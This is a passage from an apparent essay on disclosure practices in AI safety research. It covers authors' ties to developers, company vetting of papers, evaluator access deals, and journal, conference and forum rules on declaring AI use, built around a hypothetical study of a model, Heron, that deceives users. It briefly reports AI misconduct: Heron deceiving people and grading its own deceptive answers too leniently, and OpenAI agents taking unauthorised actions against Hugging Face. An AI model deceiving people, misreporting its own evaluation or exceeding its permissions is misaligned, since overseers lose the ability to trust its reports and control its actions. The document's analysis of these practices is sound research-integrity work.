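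Lin suggests starting with disclosures that the law already requires or that fit existing academic habits. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposes a public register where researchers list their interests once and then refer readers to it. This would suit safety researchers who publish often, and it would show how their ties change over time.

None of this counts against stating employment. A Brackwater employee can name her employer in one word, and employment clearly counts as an affiliation. Personal relationships are harder to disclose. In a field as small as AI safety, many researchers presumably have friends or partners at several developers, and a published list would expose the private lives of people who didn't write the paper. A commenter on the guest post suggested leaving such ties out of the published paper and disclosing them on request. Another compromise would be to tell only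 the editor.

### Which way the bias runs

Readers who adjust for a researcher's tie to an AI developer need to know which way it might bias the paper, and in safety research that isn't always clear. Drug companies almost always want their drug to look safe and effective. An AI developer may want its model to look safe, but it may also gain if the model looks alarmingly capable. A paper in which Heron carries out an elaborate deception is bad publicity, but it also advertises Heron's planning skills. Kumar notes that AI companies fund research on existential risk from AI, perhaps because it supports the idea that the technology is "world-historically powerful".

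| Who writes about Heron | Possible gain if Heron looks safe | Possible gain if Heron looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater employee | Sales, share value, less pressure from regulators | Heron seems powerful, and the safety team seems necessary |
| Employee of a rival developer | Less suspicion of the whole industry | Customers may switch |
| Academic known as a critic of AI | Few | Publications, grants, a vindicated reputation |
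| Nonprofit with funding to find risks | Good relations with Brackwater and continued access | Attention and further funding |

AI companies may avoid publishing criticism of their rivals. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on tighter vetting of papers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as work in which Google's own models did poorly. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the reason was that the company did not want to appear "hostile". Companies that can embarrass one another may prefer to hold back, or may agree to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close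 to such an agreement. Each would have had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, but also a reason to be polite about them.

Academics have incentives too. Kumar cites the philosopher Peter Königs, who argues that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it. Philosophy grants go largely to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs study. Kumar adds that chatbots have made academics' jobs harder and may threaten their status, and he repeats Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Groups funded to find AI risks are in a similar position, since a long run of reassuring results would make their next grant harder to justify.

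These biases don't necessarily cancel out, and a company tie is still worth stating. Readers can already assume that nearly every academic wants publications and grants, but they need to be told which authors work for a developer. A company can also coordinate its bias, because its management decides which of its employees' papers appear, a power universities don't normally have over their professors. Still, readers who discount Brackwater's 3.3% should be about as wary of a frightening figure from a group that uses such figures to raise money, and it would help if that group named its funders.

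### What an affiliation line leaves out

An affiliation such as "Brackwater AI" does not show whether an author owns shares in the company. Two colleagues with the same job title may own very different amounts of stock, and a professor who left the company last year may have kept more than either of them. Those shares could be worth a lot of money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes developers seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings.

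An affiliation also doesn't reveal who else had to approve the paper. Slashdot reproduces part of a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former DeepMind research scientists described a tougher vetting process that made it harder to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind responded that it still shared a lot of research with the academic world, which may well be true and is compatible with everything the scientists alleged.

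Requiring company approval to publish can distort a body of research even if every paper in it is accurate. Suppose ten Brackwater teams each study a different risk from Heron. Six get reassuring results and four get alarming ones. If the company approves all six reassuring papers but only one of the alarming ones, 86% of the published papers are reassuring, compared with 60% of all the results. All seven papers may have correct affiliations and flawless methods. Readers can't correct for this by trusting each paper less, because they don't know how many papers are missing.

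Developers have decent reasons to withhold some safety work. Delaney and colleagues mention results that would help attackers defeat a safeguard, methods that would make a competitor's model more capable, and the time it takes to write a paper. Outsiders can't tell a study withheld for any of these reasons from one withheld because it was embarrassing.

Outside researchers can face similar limits. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Some of the information a company considers secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk.

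Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies replied. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to check and approve reports from firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large. According to Stan, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

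Later agreements put some of this in writing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's staff equipment and office space but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, accepted from OpenAI in November. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

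A paper can disclose this kind of influence in a few sentences. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information and that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its comments. They also said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions. The changes to emphasis and tone are concerning, and readers are better off knowing about them. Company employees could add a similar note to their own papers, saying who approved the text and what changed as a result.

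### What company authors can see

Outsiders need permission to use things that employees use every day. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in about a month. OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November and offered them material including source code, training data and models saved partway through training, as well as conversations with the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

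This access lets employees do some research that nobody else can. If Heron gives evasive answers, a university group can measure how often, but a Brackwater employee can also compare saved versions of Heron to find when the habit began, then search the training data for examples that rewarded it. Callender, who has written more than most about industry's misuse of science, begins *Fighting disinformation with sunshine* by granting that partnerships between industry and science can be "tremendously valuable".

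A journal that refused papers from developers would therefore lose much of the evidence about how dangerous behaviour arises in training. The employees would still do the work, and the company could post it on its own website without independent review. When an author states her employer, readers also learn that she may have seen things they can't, which is a reason both to take her seriously and to be careful. If she writes that Heron's training data contained no examples of evasive answers, readers who know she works at Brackwater can see how she could know this and why someone outside the company should check it.

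## What journals, conferences and forums require on AI use

Nearly every outlet that publishes safety research bars AI tools from being listed as authors and holds the human authors responsible for everything in the paper. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) compared 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and advisory bodies and found both rules at all ten. But the outlets differ over which uses authors must declare, so the same study may need a detailed statement at one conference and none at another.

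Heron's four jobs in the Brackwater paper (polishing, proposing the hypothesis, coding and grading) show how far apart the rules are.

### Journals

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. It wants authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work, and to describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used it. They should also name the tool and its purpose, according to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. ICMJE doesn't list any exempt uses, so on a literal reading the professor would have to declare her grammar corrections. If authors don't disclose their AI use, the journal may have to take corrective action, and in some circumstances may treat the omission as misconduct.

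COPE advises journals on ethics. According to Enago, which sells editing services to researchers, COPE's August 2025 retraction guidelines list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as grounds for retraction, along with identity theft and paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers). Retraction seems harsh for an author who forgot to mention using a chatbot, and editors will presumably reserve it for worse cases.

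Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, sorts AI uses by risk. According to an October 2026 summary by Manusights, a commercial site for authors, the Springer Nature journal *Nature Methods* lets authors use AI to polish language, suggest a structure or translate. They must check and disclose extensive AI copyediting, AI-drafted summaries and AI-suggested analyses. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) prohibits uses such as fabricating data and using a model for core research reasoning without disclosure, for example by presenting a model's hypothesis as "human-derived". Heron's hypothesis would therefore be acceptable if the team declared it, but failing to declare it would be a serious breach. The Scholarly Kitchen would not have required them to declare it.

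The *Science* journals at first banned AI-generated text but lifted the ban in November 2023, Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. According to Manusights, their disclosure rules now depend on how AI was used. Authors must declare AI drafting and translation in the acknowledgements, with the model's name and version. They must describe AI data analysis in the methods section, along with any code that a model wrote or edited in a way that changed what the program does. They don't need to declare using AI to refine language, search the literature or tidy code. Manusights adds that authors should also mention AI use in the cover letter.

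The *Science* rule on code is easier to apply than most because an author can run the program before and after an edit and see whether it behaves differently. Deciding when copyediting becomes "extensive" is much harder.

### Machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS asks the least of authors in its main track. If their use of AI is an "important, original, or non-standard component" of the method, they must describe it in the experimental set-up section. They don't have to document grammar suggestions, editing help or basic code assistance.

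The NeurIPS paper would have to disclose Heron's grading, because the deception rate depends on it. Polishing is exempt. The test code is a borderline case, since writing most of an evaluation program is more than basic assistance but may not be an important part of the method. The handbook doesn't mention hypotheses, so a reader of the NeurIPS version might never learn that Heron suggested the hypotheses it was tested on.

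For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS asked authors who had used AI only for writing or formatting to report it in a survey instead of the paper. This is a sensible way to learn how common such use is without prejudicing reviewers against those who report it. NeurIPS also reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication over violations such as citing references that a model had made up.

Two smaller conferences that publish work on AI's harms are stricter. ACM FAccT may desk-reject papers whose authors don't disclose their AI use. AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, banned AI-generated text in 2025, except for text that authors present as experimental data. This exception is essential for safety research, since a paper on deception has to quote the deceptive answers. Li found no other outright ban among the ten organisations.

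| Outlet | Authors must declare | Authors need not declare | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use in producing the work | No stated exemptions | Cover letter and paper |
| *Nature Methods* | Extensive copyediting, AI-drafted summaries, AI-suggested analyses | Polishing, translation, suggestions on structure | Methods section |
| *Science* journals | Drafting, translation, data analysis, changes to what code does | Language refinement, literature searches, code formatting | Cover letter, plus acknowledgements or methods |
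| ACM | Any use beyond grammar and spelling tools | Grammar and spelling tools | Published paper |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | AI that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Editing, basic help with code | Experimental set-up section |
| ICLR 2027 | Twelve listed tasks | Sixteen other tasks, though ICLR recommends declaring them | A separate section and the submission form |

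### ICLR's rules for 2026 and 2027

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a large language model (LLM), both in the paper and on the submission form. The rule covered research ideas, experiment code and analysis as well as writing. ICLR based it on its existing code of ethics, under which researchers were expected to acknowledge all contributions to their work, so it could apply the code's penalties, including desk rejection. Even for research produced entirely by a model, ICLR asked only that a human author be accountable for it.

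It was not entirely clear whether ICLR required authors to disclose "any use" of a model or only substantial use. Li quotes ICLR wording that makes disclosure mandatory only where a model played a "significant role", and when ICLR started enforcing the rule, it threatened authors who had hidden "extensive" use. An author who had used a model only to correct punctuation could have found support for either disclosing it or leaving it out.

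For 2027, ICLR lists tasks for which authors must disclose AI use and tasks for which disclosure is only recommended. Authors put this information in a mandatory section that doesn't count towards the page limit. They don't have to follow ICLR's sample statement, and ICLR encourages them to give as much detail as they want.

The required list has twelve tasks, four of them about theory and proofs. The others include generating synthetic data, cleaning data and interpreting results. Several tasks on it are hard to tell apart from tasks on the recommended list:

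| Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|
| Implementing methods | Creating or editing software code |
| Translating | Drafting parts of the paper |
| Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming, discovering research topics |
| Designing experiments or giving feedback on them | Suggesting experimental parameters |
| Interpreting results | Summarising or analysing existing literature |

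In machine learning, people usually implement a method by writing code. If Heron wrote the program that sends requests and records answers, the team could call this implementing a method, which they must declare, or creating software, which they need not. A cautious author would declare it, but one who preferred not to could honestly cite the second list.

ICLR's rule on translation is odder. A researcher who writes her introduction in Korean and has a model translate it must say so, but one who has a model draft the introduction in English from a few notes doesn't have to, even though she did less of the thinking. The rule also mostly affects people whose first language isn't English, the group that Hosseini and colleagues feared would suffer from declaring language help. ICLR may have worried that translation can change what a claim means, but drafting can do that too.

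The most important use of AI in the Brackwater paper is grading answers, which neither list names. It resembles "support qualitative and thematic data analysis", a task that must be disclosed, and it is also part of implementing the method. Few authors would leave it out, but AI graders are common enough in safety research to deserve their own entry, ideally one where authors state which model did the grading and how it is related to the model under test.

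### A statement for the Brackwater paper

Under the 2027 rule, the Brackwater team might write:

> We used Heron, the model this paper evaluates, to propose our main hypothesis, implement our test software and grade all 600 answers as honest or deceptive. We also used it to edit the paper for readability. We did not use generative AI to create or clean data, design the experiment, translate text or interpret results. The listed tasks on theory and proofs do not apply. We searched the literature for earlier versions of the hypothesis, and two of us read and tested all the code. One of us graded a random sample of 100 answers without seeing Heron's grades, and the two sets of grades agreed on 93. This author judged ten answers deceptive, and Heron had flagged three of those ten. We take responsibility for everything in this paper, including what Heron produced.

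ICLR requires everything in the first paragraph except the sentence about editing. ICLR doesn't ask for a grader's error rate in its sample statement, so the team could have stopped at the misleading 93% and still complied. Readers learn only from the two sentences after that figure that the 3.3% in the abstract is probably far too low.

### How ICLR and NeurIPS enforced their rules

In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. An AI-text detector would flag suspicious papers, and area chairs would then look for concrete evidence such as false claims or made-up references. ICLR would act only if they found such evidence, because detectors can flag human writing by mistake.

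This protects honest authors from the software. But the evidence ICLR named consists of errors, which a paper can contain whether or not its authors disclosed their AI use. ICLR could therefore catch careless authors much more easily than dishonest ones, and would probably miss an author who let a model write everything, checked the references and declared nothing.

NeurIPS relied far more on a detector in its 2026 position paper track. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment, and much writing on AI governance takes this form. The track required people to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copyediting and similar minor changes. Authors could use AI in the research behind the paper. At submission, they had to state how they used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

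The track's chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text and flags those above 75%. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged. At Pangram's usual passage length of 250 to 350 words, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%.

The detector can flag a long passage even if a model wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter passages also made the test more lenient. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten complete position papers, three scored below 90%.

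The chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence about another 123:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
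| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless authors supplied evidence by June 15 | 123 |

With the shorter passages, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, scored at least 50%. The chairs acted against 301. They rejected papers that scored this high without a declaration of some AI use, so the other 300 or so must have included one. Declaring AI use therefore protected authors in the middle range. Few rules on AI use do this, and it is a good idea. It also means that many papers went to review with at least half their passages flagged, in a track meant for human writing.

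#### Checks for false positives

The chairs tested whether Pangram flags human writing by running it on the 159 papers that FAccT accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher, but an error rate of up to about 1.9%, or 18 papers out of 969, could plausibly produce the same result. The real risk was probably smaller, because most of the rejected papers scored far above 50% and the chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. However, the test doesn't measure how often Pangram flags writing by people who have since picked up a chatbot's habits of phrasing.

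They also took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT 5.5 alter it in ways that the rule allowed or forbade. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits and none of the permissible ones. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less. Ten passages and one model are too little evidence for rejecting papers, as the chairs partly acknowledged. An occasional mistake wouldn't matter, since a paper needed most of its passages flagged, but a paper could be wrongly rejected if its author's own style triggers the detector on every page.

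#### Objections to the NeurIPS procedure

The chairs conceded that some authors have a model rephrase only their own ideas and then verify every line, and that these authors are often indistinguishable from those who broke the rule. But they said reviewers shouldn't have to tell the two apart, and that authors who use AI heavily should keep records. This is fair as a policy for next year, but harder on people who didn't know in advance what records to keep.

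To appeal, authors had to provide an online version history with a draft from before the AI edits, a draft from just after them and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would consider other evidence if authors gave good reasons. But an honest author who had written offline and saved over the same file might have had little evidence to offer.

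The second row of the table is the hardest to defend. Two papers could both score 85%, but only one could be appealed if the other shared an author with a rejected paper. A student could lose a paper because of something a co-author did elsewhere. The 178 rejections were also final "under standard circumstances", and a mistake would do the most harm in those cases.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, decided against this approach in 2026. Its director, Philip Cohen, wrote that its moderators would insist on human judgement and "will not defer to automated systems". He did not promise perfect consistency. But human judgement is a weak way to enforce a rule about who wrote the words, because moderators can't see who wrote them either. ICLR's combination of software to find suspicious papers and people to decide on them seems best, provided that those people may also ask for drafts.

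### What reviewers are told about a declaration

Reviewers get almost no guidance on how to interpret a declaration of AI use. Li checked the 15 documents for three protections: a promise that declared AI use is not grounds for rejection, advice to reviewers on how to weigh a declaration, and a way to complain if a declaration seems to have affected the decision. Of the ten organisations, only the publisher Wiley offered any of these, promising that AI use in developing a manuscript "is not grounds for rejection".

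Even that promise is weaker than it appears. Li points out that Wiley makes it in its guidelines for authors, not in its instructions to reviewers. Wiley also has authors declare AI use in the cover letter, which only editors see. The outlets that show the statement to reviewers make no such promise.

ICLR tells reviewers to alert the area chair if they suspect an author has hidden AI use. Outlets also have detailed rules on reviewers' own use of AI, and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has a policy devoted to it. Li's analysis covers only public documents, and some organisations may brief their reviewers privately. The appeals in the NeurIPS position track came after Li's check in April 2026. They wouldn't have changed the finding much, because they let authors contest an accusation of breaking the rule, but not a low score that followed an honest declaration.

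Li argues that authors will under-report AI use if disclosing it carries a risk that staying silent doesn't. The remedy would be to put a promise like Wiley's into the reviewer guidelines, add advice on reading a declaration and open a channel for complaints. Reviewers could still mark a paper down, but only for a specific concern about the work, which they would have to name. This condition suits safety papers well, since a reviewer could reject the Brackwater paper because Heron caught three of ten deceptive answers, but not because its authors used AI.

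### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Much safety research first appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a more specialised site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. In 2025, the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to write with AI help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. The moderators suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words. Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, and first-time writers couldn't use AI text at all.

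The moderators later acknowledged that the rule on style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they had enforced "very inconsistently" on existing users. In March 2026 they replaced it with the labelling rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put AI output in a separate block that names the model. AI output includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model "substantially" edited. A footnote defines "substantially" with "We'll know it when we see it." The site also began to automatically reject established users' posts that score too high on its AI-text detector, as it already did with newcomers' posts.

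The safety researcher who dictates his drafts objected that several of his widely read posts would have needed labels. He said he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog instead. He proposed a tag showing how much AI had contributed to a post. A moderator answered that this would defeat the purpose of keeping posts as testimony, because readers of a post marked as half AI-written can't tell which half to treat as testimony.

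The moderators let his posts stand because they considered transcribing speech different from writing, and because the detector would not have flagged the posts. They also offered to check heavily edited drafts before publication for authors who stood behind every claim. Their treatment of him was reasonable, but it departs from the written rule, which he had read correctly. An author who reads only the rule will label posts that the moderators would have allowed without a label.

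Labels also have to be noticeable. LessWrong set AI text in a slightly different font, and one commenter at first thought only the paragraph with the model's name on it was AI-written. Several others found the font a poor marker.

For research papers, the bigger limitation is that the rule covers only wording. Facts and arguments found or developed with AI help count as human text if the author writes them up herself, and code is exempt. Heron could propose the hypothesis, write the tests and grade the answers, and a LessWrong post about the study would need no label as long as a person wrote it. NeurIPS's main track has nearly the opposite rule, requiring authors to declare the grading but not the writing, so neither rule ensures that readers learn about both.

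LessWrong kept its 2025 rule that posts by AI agents normally need a human collaborator who vouches for the content. The one exception is that an agent may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This exception conflicts with the accountability argument against AI authors, but it seems meant for emergencies, such as when a model knows of a danger its developer is hiding.

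### The EA Forum

The EA Forum is a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also hosts a lot of safety writing. The first version of the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post, but the forum later abandoned this requirement. While it was in place, some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures anyway. Others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it.

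On July 3, 2026, the moderators dropped the requirement. Pangram now scans every post, and the site labels those that score high enough as "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute a label. The moderators called the detector "remarkably accurate" but gave no figures. Authors can see the label while a post is still a draft, which is fair to them but also lets them reword AI text until the label disappears.

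Readers had already disagreed about the purpose of a label. One wanted to know whether he was hearing from a person, and compared undisclosed AI text to passing off a research assistant's words as one's own. Another replied that an author can repeat a model's mistaken findings in her own words, while a third saw no difference between an AI and a human ghostwriter. The point about mistaken findings seems the most important for safety research. A detector can't show whether a model ran the experiment, and the forum no longer asks authors whether one did.

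### Preprint servers and company websites

arXiv asks authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their field. Its penalties are for something else. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Examples include made-up references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed outlet has accepted. Research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Someone who checks the references and doesn't mention the AI has little to fear from it.

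arXiv's computer science section already had a stricter rule for some kinds of paper. Since October 2025, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains, it has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. An author whose paper NeurIPS rejected on its Pangram score therefore couldn't simply post it there, and would have to find another conference or journal first. The detector's mistakes, if there were any, cost those authors more than a place at one conference.

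None of these rules apply when a developer publishes a system card or research post on its own website. Anthropic disclosed that it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug that model's own evaluation, but no journal or conference rule required it to, and no reviewer could have asked about it.

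## What the rules require on employers, funding and other ties

A system card appears on the company's own website, so readers know who employs its authors. With a conference paper, they depend on what the authors declare. Many conference rules on conflicts of interest only cover who may review a paper, so a conference can be strict about its reviewers and still ask authors to tell readers almost nothing.

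### Choosing reviewers

NeurIPS and ICML use three years of employment history from OpenReview profiles to identify what they call "domain conflicts", which keep Brackwater staff from reviewing the Heron paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several large language technology conferences, has similar rules but goes back five years for supervisors and collaborators.

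These rules guard against reviewers biased in a paper's favor much better than those biased against it. Someone at a rival developer has no listed tie to Brackwater, so no automatic check stops her from reviewing the Heron paper, even though she has a commercial reason to dislike it. ACL does tell reviewers to report any other circumstance that could bias them, and NeurIPS lets people declare unlisted personal conflicts that would seriously compromise a fair review. Both provisions depend on the reviewer reporting a motive she may not notice.

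The profiles can also help readers, although that isn't their purpose. NeurIPS wants people to enter every affiliation, including a 20% consulting job, and the career section is public, so a reader who wonders whether the professor works for Brackwater on the side could look her up. But ICML asks people to use domain conflicts "judiciously" and to record internships and collaborations as personal ties in the same profile. A company's absence from a profile is therefore only weak evidence that someone has no tie to it. Neither conference asks people to list shares or free model credits there.

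In *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, Dunn, Coiera and colleagues (2016) proposed a public register of medical researchers' interests. It would keep an archived history of changes and could automatically generate the disclosure statement for each new paper. They thought it would work only if publishers, funders or employers made researchers keep their entries up to date. Machine learning already has some enforcement of this kind, since NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper if an author's profile is out of date.

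### Medical and general science journals

Medical journals have the most developed rules for telling readers about authors' funding and other ties. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) provides a standard disclosure form that its member journals require. *Declaration of competing interests*, guidance from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), follows the form. Authors first list all support for planning and preparing the paper, including study materials and publication charges. They then list grants, royalties, consulting and similar ties from the past 36 months. EASE tells authors who are unsure about a tie to declare it. ICMJE treats deliberate omissions from the form as misconduct.

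ICMJE also says the published article should report the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, any restrictions on submitting the report, and how much access the authors had to the data. If Brackwater's managers had to approve the Heron paper, or could delay it for six months, the authors would have to tell readers. NeurIPS and ICML don't ask about this in their disclosure rules, although company approval may shape the safety literature more than anyone's shareholdings do.

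ICMJE tells authors to avoid agreements with sponsors that interfere with their freedom to publish "independently when and where they choose". Most company researchers could not comply, because an employee who needs her company's permission to publish has in effect accepted such an agreement by taking the job. A journal that enforced this rule strictly would lose most papers from developers. It would be more sensible to publish them with the restriction stated, which ICMJE's reporting rule already provides for.

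*Science* and *Nature* have their own policies, neither of which mentions travel, as Patrick Lin noted in the dispute over philosophy journals.

### Machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS's separate questions about funding and competing interests are broad. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* lists staff, data labelling, hardware and cloud computing as forms of support for the paper. Competing interests include financial relationships in the past 36 months with any organisation broadly relevant to the work, "regardless of the amount of compensation". The professor would have to report her consulting fee even if it was only $100.

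The exemption for an author's primary affiliation applies to the organisation, not just the job, so NeurIPS apparently wouldn't have required the two Brackwater employees to declare their shares. They did declare them in the original version of their paper.

ICML's rule best fits safety papers. *Peer-review Ethics* gives "industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's product" as its example of a conflict that authors must disclose. This describes the Brackwater study almost exactly. Authors disclose the conflict at submission, but only the programme chairs and an integrity chair can see it. If the paper is accepted, the authors add a brief statement of relevant conflicts and financial support to the final version.

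The previous year's *Publication Ethics* from ICML was vaguer about what counted as a conflict but stricter about the final version, where authors had to include "all sources of financial support". Under the 2026 rule, they need to give only a brief summary. The new example is an improvement, but ICML could have added it and kept the word "all".

ICLR tells researchers to report conflicts of interest but doesn't give them a required place to do it. Its code of ethics requires researchers to consider their competing interests, including those from funding, and "report any possible conflicts". ICLR can reject work that violates the code. But the ICLR 2027 author guidelines leave conflicts and sponsorship to the optional ethics statement, so authors could easily conclude that they needn't mention who paid for the study. The AI-use statement is mandatory, and authors must disclose even that a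 model translated a paragraph.

At FAccT, as at NeurIPS, competing interests appear only in the accepted paper.

#### ACL's confidential disclosure

Bosten and Kleinberg complained in 2025 that ACL had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors, and suggested adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. They noted that the same researchers have to declare their conflicts when they publish in journals.

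*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024; last amended September 2025) requires authors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships "confidentially" when they submit. The clause doesn't mention a statement in the published paper, and refers to the conference policy on conflicts, which is about choosing reviewers. So the complaint still seems right as far as readers are concerned.

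ACL is much stricter about warning developers. Under the policy by Cahill and colleagues, authors who find a new way to make a model behave harmfully must try to warn its developer at least 30 days before publishing. They must also document whom they contacted, when, and whether anyone replied. This rule does not require them to tell readers if the same developer paid for the study.

ACL already has a good place for funding disclosures. Since its 2025 EMNLP conference, each accepted paper has included its authors' answers to a responsible research checklist as an appendix. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) lists topics such as data, training and computing costs, but not funding. Answering an added question about funding would take most authors a minute.

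### When reviewers and readers learn of a tie

ICML tells authors to leave acknowledgements and grant numbers out of their submissions, and rejects papers that reveal their authors, even implicitly. Hiding the employer protects authors from reviewers who dislike companies or are too impressed by them. But it also keeps reviewers from knowing that the Brackwater team was testing its employer's product, so they don't ask the questions they might otherwise ask.

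The ICML programme chairs can share "limited details" of a conflict with reviewers if they think a fair evaluation needs them, while taking care to keep the authors anonymous. That would be difficult for the Heron paper, because telling reviewers that the maker of the tested model had funded the work would reveal the company, though not the authors. Telling them still seems worthwhile, because they could then ask how the team chose its 600 requests.

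Preprints undo the blinding but may not include the full disclosure. A reviewer who finds the Heron paper's preprint, or a reader who cites it, learns that two authors work for Brackwater, but not necessarily about the professor's fee, because NeurIPS requires that disclosure only in the final version. The authors could fix this by putting the full statement in the preprint. NeurIPS discourages aggressive publicity for papers under review, but a paragraph about funding hardly counts as that.

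ICML makes only accepted papers public, NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to publish their rejected papers under their names, and ICLR reveals who wrote every submission. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* argues that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it publicly. Readers can therefore find out who wrote a safety paper that ICLR rejected, but its authors never prepare a final version in which to thank their funders.

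### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

Authors who follow GUIDE-LLM, a newer checklist, report far more than any of these conferences ask for. Feuerriegel, Barrie, Crockett and colleagues (2026) published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science*. It is for behavioural and social scientists who use language models as tools or study them directly, so it suits a study of whether Heron deceives people. It covers both declarations that safety authors have to make, and authors also report what they used models for, which versions they used and how people checked the output.

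Item G.1 is about competing interests, and GUIDE-LLM makes it one of the core items that every study should report. Authors disclose their ties to any organisation with a financial interest in language models. As well as AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, this includes technology companies that develop or invest in AI, such as Microsoft. The GUIDE-LLM form gives these examples:

- research funding or collaboration, on this project or any other
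- free access to computing power or models
- current or former professional affiliations
- personal investments, such as shares
- a family relationship with an employee

Authors must disclose these ties "regardless of whether or not you believe they impacted the research". This avoids a weakness that Dunn and colleagues found in published medical disclosure statements, which include only the interests that authors judge relevant to the article. If a statement lists no interests, readers can't tell whether the author has no ties or left out some that she thought irrelevant.

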